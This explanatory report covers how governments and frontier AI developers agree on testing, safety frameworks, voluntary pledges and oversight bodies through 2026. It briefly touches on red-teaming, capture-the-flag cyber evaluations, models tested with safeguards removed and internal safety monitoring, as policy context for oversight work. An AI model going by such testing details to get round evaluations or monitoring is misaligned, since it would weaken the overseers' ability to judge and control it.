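# How governments and frontier AI developers agree on safety protocols for more powerful models

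## Who consults whom, and about what

Since 2023, governments and the companies that build the most capable AI models have been working out how to test those models, what the companies should disclose about them and which safeguards they need. Few companies are involved, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI appear in most of the agreements. The government bodies are two testing institutes, an American intelligence agency, a White House task force and a supervisory office in Brussels. Most of what the two sides have agreed is voluntary, so no court can enforce it and a company can withdraw. The European Union relies more on law, and in June 2026 the US government also used existing legal powers to make Anthropic take models offline.

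### The basic terms

The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, describes frontier models as general-purpose AI systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. One example is Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. It proved unusually good at hacking.

Lawyers have looked for a definition that doesn't shift with the technology, and the EU and the United States have settled on different ones. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model falls into the strictest class once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, unless the developer can show that it does not belong there. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 (EO 14409), *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified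 threshold of cyber capability. Developers can count the operations they use in training, but they cannot check a model against a secret threshold, and the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned that they may not know in advance whether a model is covered. A model that was excellent at biology but mediocre at hacking would presumably fall outside the American definition.

Scaling means making models more capable by using more computing power, data and research effort, with AI now doing part of the research. The usual example is OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020. Its design was much the same as that of GPT-2, released a year earlier, but it had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) instead of 1.5 billion. GPT-3 could pick up many new tasks from a few examples, which GPT-2 could not do. Developers can predict fairly well how a larger model's average error will fall, but they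 are much worse at predicting which skills it will gain. This is a large part of why governments ask to test finished or nearly finished models instead of just approving plans for them.

The most important tests here are dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure whether a model could help cause serious harm. In a common cyber version, evaluators give the model a deliberately vulnerable computer system and see whether it can break in and retrieve a hidden piece of text. For biological weapons, they often measure "uplift", which is how much better people do at a task with the model than similar people do without it. The method for measuring uplift is still under discussion, and NIST, the US standards agency, has a draft guide out for public comment until 22 February 2027. Success on an evaluation proves that the model can do the task, but failure may only mean that the evaluators prompted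 it badly or stopped too soon.

In pre-deployment testing, someone outside the company runs tests like these before general release. According to the EA Crux Project, a wiki, the British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet this way and published their results in November 2024. A company's staff and selected customers may already be using a model before its general release. Under EO 14409, the government's window of up to 30 days comes before the developer shares the model with other "trusted partners".

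A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards and when the developer would hold a model back. The developer writes this policy and can change it. Anthropic published one of the first in September 2023. In May 2025 it put stricter security and filtering around its model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help a person with basic technical training make a biological weapon. Anthropic had not established that the model posed this danger, but under its framework, being unable to rule it out was enough to trigger the safeguards.

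### What each side needs from the other

Developers hold the models and know how they were built, so governments that want to know more have to ask them. An outsider with an ordinary paid account can use a model only with its safeguards on, and can't inspect the training data or see what the company's staff have recently found. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned companies that join the US review to expect more probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave).

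Governments know things that companies cannot easily find out, and in some cases may not lawfully hold. Intelligence agencies are better placed than software engineers to judge how close a model's answer comes to a working weapon, or which foreign hacking group is already trying a given technique. It is uncertain how much of this knowledge reaches developers, because under EO 14409 officials share their classified assessments "as appropriate", which leaves the choice to them. Governments can also compel companies to act, for instance through export controls, and a company would usually rather discuss a problem with officials than first learn of it from an order.

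Another motive is that governments are customers. The Congressional Research Service reported that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, issued three days after the order that set up the review, directed US security agencies to work with industry so that their staff could use the most advanced models widely. Handing over material also carries a risk for everyone, since federal systems holding sensitive model details would attract attackers.

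### The government bodies and their names

The UK set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, when ministers shifted its focus towards crime and national security. AISI tests models by agreement with their developers and has no power to require testing.

Its American counterpart has had three names. It started as the US AI Safety Institute, inside NIST, in November 2023, after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI safety. President Trump rescinded that order on 20 January 2025, but the institute survived. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called it "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write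 "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and by late November CAISI had become CAISSI.

The centre's work has changed less than its name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks as part of that work, and names the centre as industry's main point of contact in the US government. The centre's staff are also assigned to oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. When the centre cooperates with foreign institutes, it may therefore also be opposing their governments' rules for the American models it tests.

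The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, handles classified testing. EO 14409 requires the NSA to build its benchmark whether or not any company cooperates, but doesn't oblige developers to hand over unreleased models. Breaking Defense (2026) described the NSA's oversight as the one part of the order without an opt-out, which is true for the agency but not for developers. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the order but complained, in remarks carried by Newsday, that the administration was redoing something it had "hastily dismantled in its first year".

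The newest body is the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, which Trump announced on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission is among its leaders. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members too. Trump gave the force the task of coordinating federal efforts so that America "continues to lead the World" in the technology, according to his announcement, quoted in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that at the first official meeting, on 15 October, the members adopted a charter and commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers. The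 charter started a 120-day clock, which runs out in mid-February 2027. The members did not take up any new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the only one of these bodies that works under a law written for general-purpose AI models. It supervises the providers of these models under the AI Act and can demand documents from them. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission's legal authority did not get it quick access to Mythos, however. Before the fining powers began, Anthropic told the Commission that it needed the US government's permission to share the model, according to CNBC interviews cited by the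 trade publication PPC Land. The Commission had to seek that permission in Washington. OpenAI, by contrast, had given the Commission access to GPT-5.5-Cyber in May.

### From a meeting to an order

Governments and AI developers hold non-binding meetings to exchange information and test drafts on each other. For example, the Financial Times reported that in early July 2026 US officials and AI companies were discussing voluntary benchmarks and release timelines for new models, and who should get access to them at home and abroad (cited in Stan, 2026, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*). A company can stay away without breaking a commitment, but it loses its say in a text that its rivals may help write.

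In a public pledge, a company makes a promise and the government endorses it, often with an understanding that new rules can wait. The Biden administration collected two rounds of pledges in 2023, the second from Adobe, IBM, Nvidia and five other companies. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves, Mascellino reported. The signatories have since agreed on deadlines, including one for hiring outside auditors, but Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the commitments remain voluntary. A company that withdraws loses some reputation and some goodwill in the White House, and how much this harms it depends on what else it wants from the government.

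Under a testing agreement, a developer gives the government access to the model itself. Anthropic and OpenAI signed such agreements with the US institute on 29 August 2024, covering major new models before and after release. The government's testers can tell the developer about weaknesses it has missed. CAISI later signed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. The review under EO 14409 is a similar arrangement, and the text of the order rules out reading it as a licensing requirement. If a developer pulls out, the government does not test its next model. The Congressional Research Service listed that possibility among the order's weaknesses, and noted that the earlier agreements did not cover every frontier company or provide for publishing the results.

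The EU's code of practice was drafted under the AI Act, which applies to providers of general-purpose models whether or not they sign the code. Providers helped draft it, alongside academics and civil society groups. Those that sign take on specific commitments and get a recognised way to show that they comply with the act. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, so it has to show compliance another way and can expect more questions in the process.

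The AI Act binds developers whether or not they agree to it. They must supply information, and in return they get a known set of duties that also bind their competitors. They can avoid these duties only by leaving the market or by breaking the law and risking a fine. American companies can credibly threaten to leave the European market, which is one reason the Commission pursued a jointly drafted code.

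When the government issues a direct order, it offers the company nothing in exchange. In June 2026 the Trump administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, forcing them out of public access. The Center for American Progress called this use of export control powers unprecedented. A company that defied such an order would face civil and criminal penalties. It can challenge the order in court or negotiate to have it withdrawn, but it has to obey in the meantime.

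The stricter arrangements put some pressure on developers to accept the looser ones. A developer deciding that summer whether to join a voluntary review knew that the same government had just taken a competitor's models off the market. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress examine how that episode affects companies' willingness to comply. The review was legally voluntary but less so commercially, and commercial lawyers were already treating it as something to plan for. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days.

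The strength of an arrangement also does not indicate how much of it the public can read. Trump posted the two-page accord on social media. His administration reportedly completed the framework for the EO 14409 review in early August 2026 and kept it private. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) called for the framework's release on the ground that Congress could not sensibly write rules for frontier AI without seeing it.

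### Main steps, 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | Seven companies make voluntary safety commitments at the White House |
| 12 September 2023 | Eight more companies make similar commitments |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 |
| November 2023 | The UK and the US each set up an AI Safety Institute |
| April 2024 | The UK and the US agree to test models jointly |
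| May 2024 | Sixteen companies sign safety commitments at the Seoul AI summit |
| 1 August 2024 | The EU AI Act enters into force |
| 29 August 2024 | Anthropic and OpenAI sign testing agreements with the US institute |
| November 2024 | The two institutes publish their joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump rescinds Executive Order 14110 |
| February 2025 | The UK institute becomes the AI Security Institute |
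| 3 June 2025 | The US institute becomes CAISI |
| 10 July 2025 | The European Commission publishes the code of practice |
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act duties begin for providers of general-purpose models |
| April 2026 | Anthropic announces Mythos |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs EO 14409 |
| June 2026 | US export controls force Anthropic to take Fable and Mythos offline |
| Early August 2026 | The US government reportedly completes its voluntary review framework, unpublished |
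| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission gains power to fine providers of general-purpose models |
| 29 September 2026 | Six companies sign the White House accord |
| 4 October 2026 | Trump announces the SI Force |
| 15 October 2026 | The SI Force adopts its charter, with 120 days to report |
| 3 December 2026 | The White House publishes the first deadlines under the accord |

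## The written pledges of 2023 and 2024, and how far companies kept them

In May 2023 President Biden and Vice President Harris brought the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to the White House to discuss their responsibility for what they were building. On 21 July those four companies, together with Amazon, Meta and the start-up Inflection, announced eight voluntary commitments. Little of the bargaining between those dates is on record. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) mentions a second meeting, on cybersecurity, held at the companies' request, and lists 20 governments that officials had consulted. Harris met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders in July, but officials did not say these leaders had contributed to the text.

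By signing, the companies hoped to forestall or shape legislation through self-policing and to show that they were taking the technology seriously, according to *7 tech firms agree to AI safeguards after pressure from White House*, a New York Times report reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. Microsoft went further than the agreed text when its president, Brad Smith, also backed a licensing regime for highly capable models, O'Brien and Miller (2023) reported in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements*.

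### What the companies promised the White House

Four of the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) cover the subjects that governments and developers have argued about ever since.

The companies agreed to have their own staff and independent experts red-team every major public release within scope. They were to pay particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, bias, and a model's ability to control physical systems and copy itself.

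The companies promised to "work toward" telling each other and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. They also promised to set up or join a forum for developing common standards.

The third subject was the security of a model's weights (its parameters), since anyone who copies them has the model. The companies agreed to give access only to staff who needed it for their jobs and to run a programme for detecting insider threats.

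The companies committed to publishing a report for each significant new model, covering its safety evaluations, its limitations and the results of adversarial testing. The other four commitments concerned rewards for outsiders who find flaws, watermarks for AI-generated images and sound, research on social harms, and the use of AI against problems such as cancer and climate change.

Most of the commitments were loosely worded. They did not specify how much red-teaming was enough or what counted as a secure environment for model weights. Some called for outside scrutiny, but O'Brien and Miller pointed out that the text did not name anyone to audit the companies or hold them to account. Where a commitment mentioned particular models, it covered only those more powerful than any on the market at the time of signing. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially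 the same issues came into force.

On 12 September 2023 Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed nearly the same text. Their pledges covered new models more powerful than the company's own best one, a threshold that made more sense for firms behind the leaders. Apple joined in July 2024. The pledges were separate from Biden's executive order and outlasted it.

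### Seoul: thresholds, a deadline and a promise to stop

The next round of pledges was international and more specific. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories included Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral from France and Zhipu (now Z.ai) from China. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists four more organisations that had joined by 7 February 2025, just before the follow-up summit in Paris: 01.AI, Magic, Minimax and Nvidia.

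The companies promised that by the Paris summit they would each publish a safety framework focused on severe risks. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) sets out what a framework should contain. The company defines thresholds at which the risk from a model would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explains how it chose them, and gives concrete examples. It assesses its models against these thresholds before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. It also describes the safeguards that will keep the risk below the thresholds. If no safeguards can do this, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

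That last promise was new. In 2023 the companies had agreed to test their models and report the results, but nothing they signed obliged them to hold a model back if the results were bad.

The Seoul text also gives companies a lot of discretion. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", so it can reduce the chance of ever having to stop by setting them high. No one was appointed to judge whether a company had crossed its own threshold. Companies may change their approach as the science develops if they explain the change publicly. They may also withhold details from the public if disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, but they are still supposed to share those details with trusted actors such as their governments.

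In Seoul, governments and companies negotiated the outline of a safety framework, and each company then wrote its own contents. Governments could quote the published framework back to the company that wrote it.

### Scoring the White House pledges

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the most thorough check on the 2023 commitments, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on wording from the original text. The commitment on social harms, for instance, became four questions, including whether the company empowers its trust and safety team. A company got a point on that question if it named such a team and its documents indicated that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

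The researchers answered the 30 questions for each of the 16 signatories, using only material the companies had published by the end of 2024, not press reports or leaks. Two researchers scored every item separately, recording a source and a quotation for each, and the whole group settled disagreements. The two scorers had agreed on 363 of the 480 items, or about 76%. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording. Wording that careful readers interpret differently also makes it easy for a company to choose a reading that suits it.

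Companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple scored lowest with 13%, but had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Commitment | Average score | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | 92% | Companies that make no images or audio passed automatically |
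| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 reported capabilities, but only five reported safety evaluations |
| Research on social harms | 55% | Only Google and Inflection got the point for empowering safety teams |
| Information sharing | 53% | All 16 had joined a forum, but only two shared non-public information with government |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only Anthropic and OpenAI covered every listed risk |
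| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Reporting of flaws by outsiders | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | Most companies scored zero |

The paper gives inconsistent figures for weight security, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results section, though weight security ranks last either way. Scoring Palantir at zero in one place and 100% in the other would produce exactly this difference.

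Some of the high scores mean less than they seem to. Among the eight companies that do make images or audio, the average for watermarking falls to 84%. Every company got the point for belonging to a forum by joining a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence that companies gave the government confidential information through it. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that did share such information, did so under their testing agreements with the institute. The researchers also gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company was doing the opposite elsewhere. Meta, for example, got its point on protecting children for working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse.

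The low scores are harder to interpret, because the companies had never promised to publish evidence that they were keeping their word, except on public reporting. A zero for weight security may mean that a company protects its weights poorly, or that it sensibly keeps its security measures secret. Secrecy must explain some of the zeros, since any company has a commercial interest in preventing the theft of its weights. But it cannot explain all of them, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each disclosed something useful about their security. Secrecy is an even weaker excuse for the low score on outsiders' reports, since a company that offers rewards for finding flaws wants people to know about the rewards.

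Public reporting is the fairest test of whether the companies kept their word, because in this area they had promised to publish. Wang and colleagues found published safety evaluations from only five companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Part of the shortfall arose because very different businesses signed the same text. Several of the September signatories build few models of their own, and the researchers recommended tailoring commitments to a particular company or place in the supply chain.

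An earlier check relied on companies' own accounts. On the first anniversary of the pledges, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. Wang and colleagues summarise the results as showing progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, with less evidence of progress on information sharing and public reporting. Their own findings broadly agree, though some companies judged themselves more generously. Meta, for example, said it had met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models, which Wang and colleagues counted only as public reporting.

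### Who published a safety framework

Compliance with the main Seoul promise is easier to check, because a company has either published a framework or it hasn't. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models and first proposed such policies in 2023, keeps a list of published policies. Three signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had published detailed policies before the Seoul summit, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). By March 2025, a month after the Paris deadline, METR's list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, included twelve companies. The other nine were Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia and xAI, whose document was still marked as a draft.

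In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR still listed frameworks from the same twelve of the 20 signatories. The Technology Innovation Institute, 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral and Zhipu had published nothing that METR counted. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve documents and shows that they vary a great deal. All twelve companies described safeguards for deployment and some form of accountability, and eleven covered the security of weights. But only nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine stated conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight stated conditions for halting its development. These last three elements are closest to the core of the Seoul text, and only six companies had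 all of them: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Cohere had none of the three. Its framework dealt with malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, which are serious but not the kind of catastrophe the governments had in mind. A gap in METR's table does not prove a breach, because a company could in principle satisfy the Seoul text with some other kind of threshold, such as an estimate of risk.

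Companies with thresholds also measured their models against different baselines. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI asked whether a model gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind used a baseline without generative AI. Meta asked how far frontier AI would "uniquely enable" an attack, which leaves room to discount help that the attacker could get elsewhere. As other models improve, a company using Meta's wording could conclude that its latest model adds little, while OpenAI's baseline remains fixed at 2021. The same model could therefore trigger one company's safeguards and not another's, even if both companies followed their frameworks faithfully.

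METR compared what the companies had written but did not assess whether they followed it. That question has usually come up only when something visibly went wrong.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's limitations and safety tests. In April, Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) compared the omission with three promises: the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and a code of conduct that the G7 countries had adopted. Google replied that the model had gone through "pre-release testing", including internal evaluations. It did not answer when Fortune asked whether the British or American institute had tested the model, though it had given AISI earlier Gemini models.

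On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties took up the complaint in an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI. TIME named the former defence secretary Des Browne and the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron among the signatories. The parliamentarians wrote that releasing the model without details of its safety testing "sets a dangerous precedent", and asked Google to clarify its commitment. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, described the safety report as delayed, a lesser charge than never publishing one. Google confirmed that AISI did not have access to the model before its release.

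Whether Google broke a promise depends on how strictly one reads the wording. In 2023 the company agreed to publish a report for every significant new release, but the text contains no deadline. In Seoul it promised transparency about its risk assessments, again without a date, and agreed to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". A late report and no government test before release are both consistent with that wording, but much harder to reconcile with its purpose. People decide in the first days whether to build on a new model, and a safety report that arrives weeks later cannot inform that decision.

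The parliamentarians could do little more than write the letter, because Britain had helped to convene the Seoul summit but had no law that let a minister demand the report or fine the company for not publishing it. Google could easily have set a fixed deadline for the model card, which would have settled the argument.

### How companies loosened the promise to stop

The dispute over Gemini was about documentation. Several companies have since revised the most demanding pledge they made in Seoul, which was to hold back any model they could not make safe enough.

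METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions of Anthropic's framework between September 2023 and May 2025 and another five since February 2026. The important change came in version 3.0, in February 2026. Anthropic had previously committed to pausing on its own if its safeguards fell short. Under version 3.0, it would consider a pause, depending on what its competitors were doing.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, found that Anthropic and other developers had retreated from their commitments. It said that OpenAI had left room in its framework to adjust its requirements in response to competitors, and that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. It also found that Meta had backed away from its pledge to "stop development" if a model reached the critical risk threshold and the company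 could not mitigate the risk. One of the index's reviewers judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

In defence of the change, a company can reasonably argue that a careful developer that stops while others carry on loses its influence over how the technology develops, and that the world may be no safer. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if well-resourced developers in several countries stop together on verifiable terms. If every developer makes its restraint conditional on everyone else's, however, none has to stop first. The Seoul text also has no exception for what competitors do. Its clause letting companies change their approach gives the change some support, but it is a stretch to read that clause as permission to drop the outcome the approach was meant to secure.

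The index covers much more than the pledges. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators, public documents up to 3 June 2026 and survey answers from five of the companies. The reviewers chose their own weights and had to take official company reports as true. The institute is also not neutral on AI risk. One of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence, and the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said when the index came out that the companies were "sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The factual entries on which companies signed and published are more reliable than the grades. The 2025 scores below come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which used a somewhat different set of indicators.

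| Company | Signed at Seoul | Published a framework | Framework grade, 2026 | Overall score, summer 2025 | Overall score, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B- | 2.64 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | 2.10 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | 1.76 | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C- | 1.06 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | D- | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D- | Not graded | 0.87 |
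| xAI | Yes | Yes | D | 1.23 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F | Not graded | 0.33 |

The maximum score is 4.3, and an average of 2.66 earns a C+. Most scores rose a little over the year, but xAI's roughly halved. Signing at Seoul is a poor guide to a company's score. Alibaba, which never signed, scored higher than xAI and Mistral, which did. Publishing a framework does not guarantee a high score either. xAI has one, but the reviewers found no procedure in it that links crossing a threshold to a decision about deployment, so the thresholds do not bind the company to anything.

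Even the better frameworks leave the final decision with management. OpenAI's leadership can override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and reviewers could not tell who at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without senior executives' approval. The frameworks rarely set quantitative thresholds. But they have become longer and in some ways better. Google DeepMind's now also covers manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company, and Anthropic has committed to outside checks on whether it follows its own procedures.

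A company can weaken a promise and still act cautiously. Two months after loosening its pause commitment, Anthropic held Mythos back from general release because of the model's hacking ability. It offered the public a safeguarded successor, Fable 5, only in June. The decision was costly because paying customers were waiting. But Anthropic made it voluntarily, and its competitors had no obligation to do the same.

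### Did the pledges change behaviour?

Given this record, the pledges may have made companies do things they would not otherwise have done, or the companies may only have written down their existing practices and let the White House announce them. Experts were already making the second argument in July 2023, when the New York Times described the rules as largely "the lowest common denominator".

The evidence on the White House commitments favours the sceptics. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the seven companies that signed first scored an average of 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed in September. The first group had only two months' head start, and both had more than a year before the scoring. The researchers suspected that the early signatories' practices fitted the text better from the beginning, as one would expect if the text had been written around them. The gap is wider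 between members and non-members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in the month of the first pledges. Its six members took the top six places and averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%.

All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which any company selling a model would do anyway. They complied much less with promises that cost money or invited criticism, such as publishing safety evaluations or giving a safety team real authority.

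Some evidence suggests that the pledges did change what companies did. The 2023 commitments called for a forum on safety, and companies set up the Frontier Model Forum almost at once. A year later, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models, which went well beyond what they had publicly done before. But the companies may have been planning the forum before they signed, and by the time of the testing agreements, Biden's executive order had given them other reasons to cooperate. Nobody measured what the companies were doing before July 2023, and every company in the study had signed, so there is no baseline or comparison group.

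The Seoul commitments offer better evidence that the pledges changed what companies did. Nine developers that had no detailed framework in May 2024 had published one within a month of the Paris deadline, and in the nine months after that METR added no new names to its list. Companies acting on their own schedules would be unlikely to publish so close together. xAI's draft also looks as if it was written to meet the deadline. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the commitments mostly confirmed what they had already written. For example, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 under a policy that predated the summit.

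The most likely explanation is that the Seoul commitments worked where they called for a specific document by a specific date. A missing framework is easy to notice, and a company with thousands of employees could write one with little effort. Keeping the promise to stop would require a major sacrifice when it applied, and an outsider could rarely tell whether it did. Companies kept the promise to write frameworks fairly well, but they rewrote the promise to stop when competition made it harder to keep.

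Evidence that companies are keeping their pledges is weaker after 2025, because regulation now covers similar commitments. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and signatories to the EU's code of practice are expected to define measurable risk tiers. A company that updates its framework in 2026 may be honouring what it signed in Seoul, but it is more likely preparing for a regulator. Legislators borrowed the idea of a framework from documents that companies were already publishing, and this may be the pledges' most lasting effect.

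To avoid this uncertainty in future, Wang and colleagues proposed that each company report, six months after making a pledge, what it had done under each commitment, so that outsiders could see what the pledge had changed. Anthropic already keeps a public page listing its commitments and what it has done under each, and the researchers saw no reason the other large developers could not do the same.

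## Agreements that let government institutes test models

The pledges of 2023 and 2024 mostly left companies to report on themselves. Testing agreements let government staff work with a model directly, often before its public release, so they may learn things the company has not published. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have such agreements with CAISI, the American testing centre. All but xAI also work with AISI in Britain.

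### What the companies signed

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first American agreements with the U.S. AI Safety Institute in August 2024. These were memoranda of understanding, which Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described as not legally binding. They covered "major new models", but NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* did not define "major", so the companies presumably decide which models qualify. The institute and each company would also study how to measure and reduce risks, and the institute would suggest improvements with its British counterpart.

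The Trump administration kept these agreements but rewrote them. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson said that OpenAI and Anthropic were also working under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The 2024 announcement was mostly about safety research, whereas NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* puts national security first and provides for tests in classified environments. It also adds a new purpose, keeping the government informed about "the state of international AI competition".

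The British government has published its memoranda with OpenAI and Google DeepMind in full, and both are vague about testing. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which runs AISI, signed them for the government. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), cooperation "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) is firmer: it promises AISI "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models and runs for 36 months. Neither document is legally binding, and neither specifies which models AISI will get, how long before release it will get them, or how many days it will have them.

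Testing takes up only a small part of each memorandum. OpenAI's memorandum also covers data centres and AI tools for civil servants, and Google's covers a possible version of Gemini for government departments. Google's memorandum rules out any advantage or disadvantage in procurement, but ministers who wanted a longer test would still have to press a company whose products and investment their own department is seeking.

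Microsoft signed agreements with both institutes in May 2026. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes joint work on testing its frontier models and assessing their safeguards. The British agreement also includes research on how chatbots deal with users in sensitive situations, according to UK AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*.

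### From notice to release

A test begins when the developer tells the institute that a new model is nearly ready. The developer also sets the launch date, so it largely controls how much time the testers get.

The two sides then have to agree on what access testers will get. If a model refuses to answer a question about weapons, evaluators can't tell whether it could have answered, so they want a version that refuses less. NIST says that developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, which implies that they don't always do so. To test how well the safeguards work, evaluators need a version with the protections that customers will get. For that work in 2025, OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, model variants without some safeguards, and a view into its internal safety monitoring, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI CAISI UK AISI partnership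 strengthens AI security through joint red teaming*, which summarizes the company's account.

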